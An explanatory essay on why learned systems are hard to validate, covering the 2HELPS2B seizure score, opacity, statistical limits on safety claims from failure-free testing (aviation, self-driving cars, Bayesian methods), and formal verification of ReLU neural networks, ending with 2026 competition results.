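# Why complex learned systems are hard to validate, and how their harms can be weighed against their benefits

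## What validation means and why learned systems resist it

A learned system is software that gets its behaviour from data. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing any loan above five times the applicant's income. The makers of a learned system instead write a general formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that tunes those numbers until the outputs match a collection of examples. Hospitals use learned systems to estimate the risk of disease, banks use them to score borrowers, and courts use them to predict who will reoffend. The large language models behind chatbots are also learned systems.

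Learning from examples is useful where nobody can write the rules. No one has managed to write code that specifies which arrangements of pixels show a cat, but anyone can sort photographs by whether they show one, and engineers can fit a system to the sorted photographs. Because the resulting system has no written rules to consult, nobody can look up what it will do with an untried input. People who want to rely on it must collect evidence about its behavior, as they would for a new drug, and decide when they have enough.

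### How engineers fit a system to data

Most of the hard cases involve neural networks. A network is a long chain of simple sums: each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds the results and puts the total through a fixed curve before passing it on. The weights are the parameters. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual way of fitting them. Researchers begin with random weights and a stock of labelled examples. They run an example through the network and use a loss function to measure how far the output lies from the true label. Then they work out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

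new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate sets the size of each step. Researchers repeat the step over many examples until the loss is low. Nobody chooses any particular weight or decides what it should stand for.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, since one with enough weights can memorize the examples. So researchers measure the error on a separate test set that they don't train on. If the network does well, they accept it and usually deploy it. If not, they change the settings and train again.

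The logic is sound only if the test cases are fresh and come from the same source as the cases the system will handle in use. Repeated testing and retuning makes the test cases less fresh. Ustun and Rudin (2016) note in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that when researchers choose a model's settings by its test results, those results overstate how well it will do. The second condition fails when there is a distribution shift, meaning that the cases the system handles in use differ from those used to build and test it.

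### Validation, verification and audit

A small medical example shows the difference between three activities that people often confuse. Doctors in intensive care may use an electroencephalogram (EEG) to continuously record the brain activity of patients with brain injuries, and they want to know who is likely to have a seizure. Working with Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin fitted a risk score to 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 variables to choose from. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, uses six yes-or-no items. Five are worth one point each, including a history of seizures and any pattern that repeats faster than twice a second. The sixth, a type of brief rhythmic discharge, is worth two. A doctor adds the points and looks up the risk in a printed table.

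Verification means showing that a system meets a written specification, by proof where possible. The neurologists required that the points agree with established medical knowledge, so that the score could never suggest that earlier seizures lower the risk. The item for earlier seizures adds one point, so anyone can verify that the requirement holds for every patient.

Validation means gathering evidence that a system does what its users need, in the conditions where they will use it. NIST, the US standards institute, adopts a similar definition from the quality standard ISO 9000 that emphasises a specific intended use. Examining the points in the 2HELPS2B seizure-risk score can't show whether patients with two points really have seizures about a quarter of the time. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) tested this using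 the records of 2,111 new patients at six centres.

| Points | Risk in the printed table | Seizures in the original data | Seizures in the new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The team had set the pass mark at an average gap of less than 5% between predicted and actual risk. The score's gap was 4.0%, compared with 2.7% in the original data. Its AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.804. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random patient who had a seizure above a random patient who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither change was statistically significant. But the printed table understates the risk in every row from one point upwards, and its figure for two points was already too low in the data used to produce it. Passing validation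 therefore means that someone has judged errors of this size tolerable for this purpose.

The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation in 1984. Course slides from UC Irvine summarize his definitions as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. A score with every sign correct but every risk too low by half would pass verification and fail validation.

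An audit is a search for faults in a system, using either its outputs alone or access to its inner workings. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica used only outputs to audit COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, because they had no access to its formula. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) recounts that they reported apparent racial bias in its scores. Auditors need neither a specification nor a pass mark, which makes the method flexible, but the reliability of a clean result depends on how thoroughly they searched.

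Validation applies to a particular use and does not automatically carry over to others. Struck and colleagues included only patients with at least 12 hours of EEG. Many hospitals can afford only a routine recording of 20 to 30 minutes, and Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, had to test the score again on 670 such recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. The score had not changed, but the patients and the length of recording had, which is a distribution shift. Seizures still became more common as the score rose, from 12% at one point to 100% at four or more. This supports the ranking but gives little evidence about whether the printed percentages hold at the top of the scale, where the group was tiny. A change of purpose also calls for new evidence. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired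 Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the score also relates to waking after sedation and to death in hospital, which no result about seizures could answer.

### Sixty-four cases and 256 to the power 3,072

Six yes-or-no items allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, few enough for a doctor to write on one sheet of paper and go through one by one. One combination scores zero, five score one point, eleven score two, and so on up to one that scores seven. Sixteen of the 64 never arise, because one item counts only when another is present. The printed risks come from a one-line formula. With *s* points, the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − *s*)), which gives 50% at three points and 27% at two.

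An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) explains that medical point scores are interpretable because they use few terms and each term's weight makes sense to someone who knows the field. CHADS2, a score for stroke risk, has five items worth one or two points each, and every item is a well-known risk factor.

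A small image classifier might take as input a colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high, about the size of a desktop icon. Each pixel has three colour values, which makes 3,072 inputs, and each input can take 256 levels. There are therefore 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, or roughly 10 to the power 7,398. A computer that had checked a billion pictures a second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10 to the power 27.

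Nearly all of those pictures are coloured static that no camera will ever produce, so the raw count exaggerates the difficulty. But to check only the pictures that matter, a tester would need a rule that separates them from the rest, and the learned system was used because no such rule was available. The lack of such a rule also hinders verification, because "contains a cat" is not a specification that anyone can check a network against the way the neurologists checked the score against theirs. Testers are left with sampling, which requires a very large number of pictures when the failures that matter are rare.

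The score still needs validation even when all 64 cases are listed. The list shows what the score will output for each patient, and a neurologist may spot an absurd row. But only records of what happened to real patients, in the original data and again in the new data, could show that an output of 27% should have been nearer 34%.

### Secrecy, missing expertise and mismatch

A system is opaque when people, including experts, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, which call for different remedies: deliberate secrecy, observers' lack of technical expertise, and a mismatch between how learned systems calculate and how people reason.

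Secrecy is a legal and commercial matter. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) begins with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison. The judge cited, among other things, a COMPAS assessment that put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The company behind COMPAS treats its algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it assessed his risk. A court can remove this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure. When a system is opaque because understanding it takes expertise, a court can call an expert witness, as it would for a disputed bridge design. Chesterman, who divides the field much as Burrell does, thinks the law has long had ways to handle both.

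Mismatch is a harder problem because a neurologist thinks in features that have names, such as earlier seizures, while the numbers inside a network need not correspond to anything anybody has a word for. A single weight may contribute a little to many unrelated outputs. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers had the code and every parameter but could not explain how it came up with its strategies.

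In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys had already given a general definition of opacity for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to trust its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. People then have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament.

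By this definition, opacity is relative, so the same program can be opaque to a judge and clear to its developer, or opaque this year and clear the next. Disclosing a program and training people to read it do not remove essential opacity. But Humphreys's test is too easy to meet in one respect. A weather simulation counts as essentially opaque because it runs through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, although meteorologists know which physical equation each step helps solve. Burrell's mismatch is a further problem, because a person with unlimited time could follow every multiplication in a network and still have no reason, in human terms, for the answer.

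### Opacity in the learning itself

Stein and Raidl argue that the process of fitting the network is also opaque, even to people with complete access to it, so studying that process may not solve this problem. They compare fitting with complex systems in nature such as weather or animal populations.

Stein and Raidl first point to sensitivity to starting conditions. The standard illustration is a formula from population biology that repeatedly replaces a number *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. In neural networks, the method for drawing the random starting weights matters most. Stein and Raidl cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio (2010) in which changing only that method shifted the error on test data by up to 12%, and by He and colleagues (2015) in which one method produced a working network and another failed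 to converge.

Feedback is another reason learned systems are hard to validate. During training, each weight's update depends on the current values of all the other weights and changes their later updates. Researchers therefore struggle to find a usable formula for where realistic networks will end up. They have to run the training and generalise from what they observe, which has the usual weaknesses of statistical inference from experiments.

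A learned system also depends on context, meaning the training data and the order in which they arrive. Koh and Liang (2017) altered a single training image so slightly that the eye could not detect the change. After they retrained the network, it changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

The comparison with natural chaos is loose, because swapping one recipe for another is a bigger intervention than nudging a number from 0.51 to 0.52. Stein and Raidl concede that the argument depends on what counts as a small change. They also conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, but this is a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, a hospital that refits its model to last year's patients has a new system, and the evidence it gathered about the old one may no longer apply.

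### Published in full and still not understood

Complexity and opacity are different properties, and a system can have one without the other. If a manufacturer sealed 2HELPS2B inside a monitor and kept the points secret, the device would be opaque to doctors even though it only adds six small numbers. A large program that dozens of engineers wrote over many years may be extremely complex and still be understandable to a patient specialist, because somebody once wrote down the purpose of each part.

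A developer can also publish a network's code, training data and every weight, yet hardly help readers understand its predictions. Ross quotes the computer scientist Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who say that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the network made it, even if they can inspect every weight. Publication removes secrecy and gives auditors much more to work with, but it does not address mismatch. A post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces to account for the output, may help, but somebody then has to check that explanation.

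None of this shows that people should refuse to use opaque systems. Chesterman observes that medicine accepts drugs on the basis of clinical trials even when nobody is sure how they work. Ross notes that patients act reasonably when they defer to doctors whose reasoning they could not follow. People dispute whether these comparisons hold for criminal sentences or loans. NIST advises basing deployment on how trustworthy the system is in its context and on the relative risks, costs and benefits. That is sensible, but it leaves open the two central questions of what anyone can know about such a system before using it, and what they should decide when that knowledge is not enough.

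## How much testing a safety claim needs

When nobody can interpret a system's inner workings, the most direct evidence about it comes from running it many times and counting the failures. If a failure could kill someone, the best result testers can hope for is no failures, so they must know how much failure-free testing is enough to support a claim of safety.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, which could be a patient, a mile of driving or an hour of flight. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the system passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 100 trials on average has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row and about a 5% chance of passing 300. After 300 trials without a failure, testers say they have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in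 100, because a system with that rate or a higher one would have had a 95% or greater chance of failing by then.

For the general rule, set the chance of a clean run at 5% or less and solve for *n*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A claim of one failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of one in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7/*p*.

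For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so a claim of one failure in 10,000 trials needs 46,000 trials without a failure. Littlewood (2000) gives this figure in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* and reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The rule is therefore practical when the claim is modest and trials are cheap to run.

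A 95% confidence level describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If nearly all the systems developers submit are bad, many of those that pass will be bad too.

### A million years of flight tests

Aviation needs far greater reliability than one failure in 10,000. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that only just meets this requirement has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft carries many such systems.

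Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) what it would take to check a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
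|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. The table also understates the testing needed, because a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. A test with no failures would have to run three times as long to support the claim with 95% confidence.

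Developers usually test a program, fix the bugs they find and test again, and the failure rate falls as they go. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this decline and extend it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. If the curve could be trusted, nobody would need to test that version long enough to see it fail.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. The first program failed on 98% of its inputs after one bug was removed, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after six were removed. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so the target of one failure in a billion flights is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The curve reaches that level after developers remove 23 bugs, but they would first have to find the 23rd, which would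 cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. At normal running speed, finding that bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

Faster testing helps less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli estimate that finding the last bug in a slow system, which takes one input a minute, would still take 19 to 66 years with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use. Flight control systems take ten or more inputs a second, and their developers can do little to change that rate. Someone also has to determine whether each output was right.

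Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion independently. In their records from one command-and-control system, the average time between failures was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the time between failures less than fourfold. Returns diminish because testing finds the common faults early, and those that remain are rare. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

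They also derived a rule of thumb for clean records. Take an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has watched it run for a time *t*₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, there are even odds of another thousand and about a 9% chance of another ten thousand. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more clean hours must first observe a billion, or start with some other reason for confidence.

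In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that the limit on reliability claims depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000, though readers often credit them with one. They add that cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct. Aviation's software standard sets no numerical failure rate for software.

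### Miles without a death

In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel before their safety could be compared with these rates.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
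|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The 3/*p* rule gives the figure of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. By the same formula, a car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The test is good at excluding dangerous cars, but it would also exclude many that would save lives.

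The 8.8 billion miles must include deaths, because testers estimate the rate by counting them. The random error shrinks relative to the count as the count grows. To be 95% confident of the rate to within 20%, testers need about 96 deaths, which is (1.96 / 0.2)², and at the human rate that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Since the estimate is available only after about 96 people have died, no one could use it as a check before release.

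Kalra and Paddock calculate the 11 billion miles by assuming that the car is 20% safer and that its developer wants an 80% chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the test would miss the improvement half the time. If the car were only 5% safer, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles. All these comparisons treat the human death rate as fixed and known, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for that uncertainty would add miles.

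Crashes and injuries are common enough that road tests can realistically measure how often they happen. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, and robotaxi fleets have since driven far more. But a low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only if the software's crashes are fatal about as often as those of human drivers. That may not be true if the software makes different mistakes.

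### Adding what engineers already believe

All the figures so far are based only on test results. Engineers normally know more from studying the design, running simulations and building similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible failure rates, and then shifts probability towards the rates that fit the results better.

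When no failures have been observed, the answer depends largely on the choice of prior, and few assessors can defend a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target." Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

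Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND problem. They imagined a company that aims to make its car 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident, before any road test, that it has succeeded. They asked how many miles without a death would justify 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

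In the worst case consistent with the company's belief, the car has a 90% chance of just meeting its target and a 10% chance of having a death rate slightly above the human one. The odds that it meets the target start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The test miles without a death therefore have to be only 2.1 times as likely if the car meets its target as if it doesn't, which takes 69 million miles. A company with only 10% prior confidence starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, well over the 275 million from the 3/*p* rule.

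The method does reduce the miles needed, but most of the 95% confidence was there before testing began. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so the road test alone is weak evidence of greater safety. Since the company has no stated belief about rates below its target, no number of miles without a death can justify a claim stricter than the target. Once deaths occur, the method requires far more miles than the classical one. To support a rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's classical approach.

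The safety claim then depends on the basis for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the figure could rest on a separate safety subsystem that monitors the learned driving software and stops the car if something goes wrong. Such a subsystem can be simple and contain no learned parts, so engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. They would then look up how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, had proved free of dangerous faults.

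There is little data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting it. Their earlier paper also shows that a short track record is weak evidence, even when it is perfect. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. If the method is used to show that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, confirming just one success by driving alone would take about 27.5 billion failure-free miles.

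A little doubt also goes a long way. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of one in 10 million per flight, and that the other 10% are much worse, at one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the safety analysis was wrong. Strigini therefore recommends backup claims, which still hold if the main one fails. If the engineers could show that even a bad model has an accident probability of at most one in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. Safe operation then brings it down further.

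### What one failure does to the calculation

Recent work has made the method more general and stricter. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found the worst-case prior for estimating how likely a system is to handle its next *m* tasks correctly, which operators often want to know. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free trials to be 99% sure that the system will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. Salako and Muhammad then kept only part of that assumption, fixing the probability that the rate falls in each of three broad ranges and assuming the worst case within each range. The requirement rose about tenfold, to 46,861 trials, because the shorter test had relied on the exact shape of a prior that the assessor probably picked for convenience.

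They also found cases in which a single failure can permanently prevent an assessor from supporting a claim. Suppose the assessor's evidence supports a belief that the failure rate is probably below some level, but that level is too high for the claim. After one failure, a sceptic can argue that the true rate is exactly at that level, and no run of successes will rule this out. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence of a stricter bound before testing starts.

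When records show that a system failed but not how, even a worst-case calculation based on the total number of failures may be far too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its next manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. A good monitor might almost never make one of these two mistakes, so a single instance of that mistake is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure can't use that evidence. In one of the paper's scenarios, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion decisions without a failure. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs roughly 1,000 times as many further successes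 to recover the lost confidence as one who doesn't. With no failures on record, the missing detail makes no difference.

### Trials that resemble each other and roads that differ

Every calculation above assumes independent trials. A car's miles come in long stretches of similar weather, traffic and streets, so 1,000 miles on one dry motorway are closer to a few trials than to 1,000. If cases arrive in batches of 100 near-copies, a test of 3/*p* cases provides only a hundredth of the independent evidence the rule requires. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the assumption with a model in which results can depend on earlier ones, and finds that even small departures from independence matter a good deal.

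The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad shows that when the assessor has any doubt about whether trials are independent, worst-case confidence rises with the number of clean trials at first, but later falls towards zero. An excellent system would produce a very long clean run, but so could a system whose failures come in clusters and that has not yet met the conditions that trigger them. In the worst case, a longer run increasingly favours the second explanation.

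The tests must also match the conditions of use. Littlewood stresses that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to calculate its failure rate in one environment from tests in another. Engineers can at least list the kinds of emergency a reactor protection system must handle, but testers of a learned system usually have no such list. They can collect cases from real use, but those cases reflect the places and months they came from.

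Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a car that has driven safely through a winter and now has to drive through the summer in the same city with the same software. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of what the car meets in winter and 9% in summer. If the car failed only in such situations, and equally often in each, its failure rate would be 56% higher in winter. Moving from winter to summer is therefore the easy direction, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 clean summer ones. When the car already has 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90%. More winter driving adds almost nothing beyond that, because it can't reduce the remaining 10% doubt about whether winter is a fair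 guide to summer.

### Every update starts a new record

The rule also assumes that the system under test is the one people will use. Developers often retrain learned systems, partly to fix failures found in testing. A fix may work, do nothing or introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad the new fault could be. Littlewood concludes that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last fix.

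Littlewood's advice to start the record afresh after each change is harder to follow for learned systems than for ordinary software. A programmer who corrects one function can often show that the rest of the program has not changed. Retraining may change every weight in a network, and Koh and Liang used an altered image to show how far the effects can spread. The RAND fleet of 100 cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If its developer updates the software monthly and restarts the count each time, even a clean record can support only the claim that the fleet's death rate is at most about 150 times the human rate. Freezing the software would preserve the record but leave every known fault unfixed in cars on the road.

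Zhao and colleagues looked for a middle ground between keeping the old evidence and discarding it. They supposed that the makers had updated the car that reached 95% confidence after 69 million clean miles. How many miles the new version needs depends on how sure the makers are that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the update did no harm | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
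| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version still needs more than a quarter of the original test miles. At 80% confidence, it needs more miles than the old version did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the company began with a 90% belief that the old version met its strict target, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. It could try to justify a 90% belief that the new version meets the target too, but it would need new evidence.

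More driving in the old version can't remove the doubt about the update either. Past a certain point it increases the doubt, because an extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was close to perfect, and in the worst case the update made it less safe. To be confident in the update, the company needs evidence of how the new network behaves that doesn't require driving it for millions of miles. The strongest such evidence would be a mathematical proof about the network.

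## What can be proved about a neural network

A proof can cover every input in a region, whereas a test shows what a network does with only one. Suppose engineers want to prove that a network's output stays below some limit for every input in a given range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that programs called verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in the range whose output reaches or exceeds the limit. Finding one disproves the claim and gives the engineers a failing case to study, while showing that none exists proves the claim.

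A proof doesn't depend on the assumptions behind statistical testing, such as that trials are independent or that inputs are tested as often as they come up in use. But it covers only the specified property, over the specified region of inputs, for one set of weights. After retraining, engineers have to run the verifier again, although that may take minutes, while repeating road tests would take millions of miles of driving.

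### A network with two units

Most verification research concerns units that use a curve called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

output = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

An input of 0.4 gives 0.4 + 0, and an input of −0.4 gives 0 + 0.4. The output is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to work this out from the weights.

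The simplest method is to bound each unit separately. Each can output at most 1, so their total is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the two units never reach 1 on the same input. The first does so only when *x* is 1, and the second only when *x* is −1.

Splitting the range into two cases makes the bound exact. If *x* is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

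Each unit can be on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero), so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty units have about a million, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations never occur, but the verifier has to determine which ones. For example, the two units above are never both on.

### What NP-completeness rules out

There is probably no shortcut that avoids the combinations for every network, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit this result to the makers of Reluplex, a verifier from 2017.

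A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be rewritten as a question about a network. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition. For each puzzle, researchers can build a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore provide a fast way to solve every such puzzle, as well as thousands of problems in scheduling and design that people have failed to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such verifier exists, though nobody has proved it.

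NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, a kind of logic puzzle, with up to 100 variables and a limit of about 100 seconds per network. NP-completeness also limits only verifiers that must always reach an answer, so one that may return "unknown" can be fast on every network.

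Despite this limit, checks on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have become much faster. The system consists of 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible turn instructions. When researchers first checked ten safety properties on these networks, some checks took seconds, some took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a time limit of under two minutes each. The winner needed about two seconds for many of them.

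### Bounding with lines, then splitting

The leading tools use a method called bound propagation and add case-splitting where it falls short. Bound propagation replaces the separate limits on each unit with straight lines. Suppose the input *z* to a ReLU unit lies between *l*, which is negative, and *u*, which is positive. The unit's output never rises above the line that joins its values at the two ends:

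ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

The unit's output also never falls below any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1. Because the lines still depend on the input, the verifier can add them and cancel terms. In the two-unit network, the first unit is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to exactly 1, so the verifier can prove the claim without splitting.

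In a deeper network, the verifier works back from the output, substituting one layer's lines into the next until only the inputs remain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show how much the cancelling matters by replacing the lines with separate limits in parts of some networks that recognize handwritten digits. The computed bounds changed by up to 6 in a network with four layers and by almost 800 in one with six.

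The limits that lines give are sometimes too loose. For example, the network ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best available lines give a limit of 0.75. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits one unit into its on and off cases and recomputes the bounds in each. If *x* is negative, both units are off and the output is 0. If *x* is zero or more, the first unit outputs *x* and the second outputs at least *x* − 0.5, so the difference is at most 0.5. One split is enough here. In larger networks, the verifier keeps splitting wherever the bounds are too loose, until it has proved the limit in every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time.

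The difficulty of a proof therefore depends largely on how many units could be either on or off within the region. A small region leaves most units fixed, which makes claims about small changes to one input much easier to prove. One set of competition networks was made by rewriting existing networks so that more units could be in either state. The rewritten networks gave the same outputs but were harder to verify, which shows that difficulty does not depend only on the size of the task.

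### The 2026 competition

The competition gives every tool the same networks, claims and time limits. In 2026 the main track had 467 networks and 3,373 claims. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the claims (94%), proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182.

| Task | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
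| Sorting sentences into two classes | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying pictures with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sorting pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying photographs with VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

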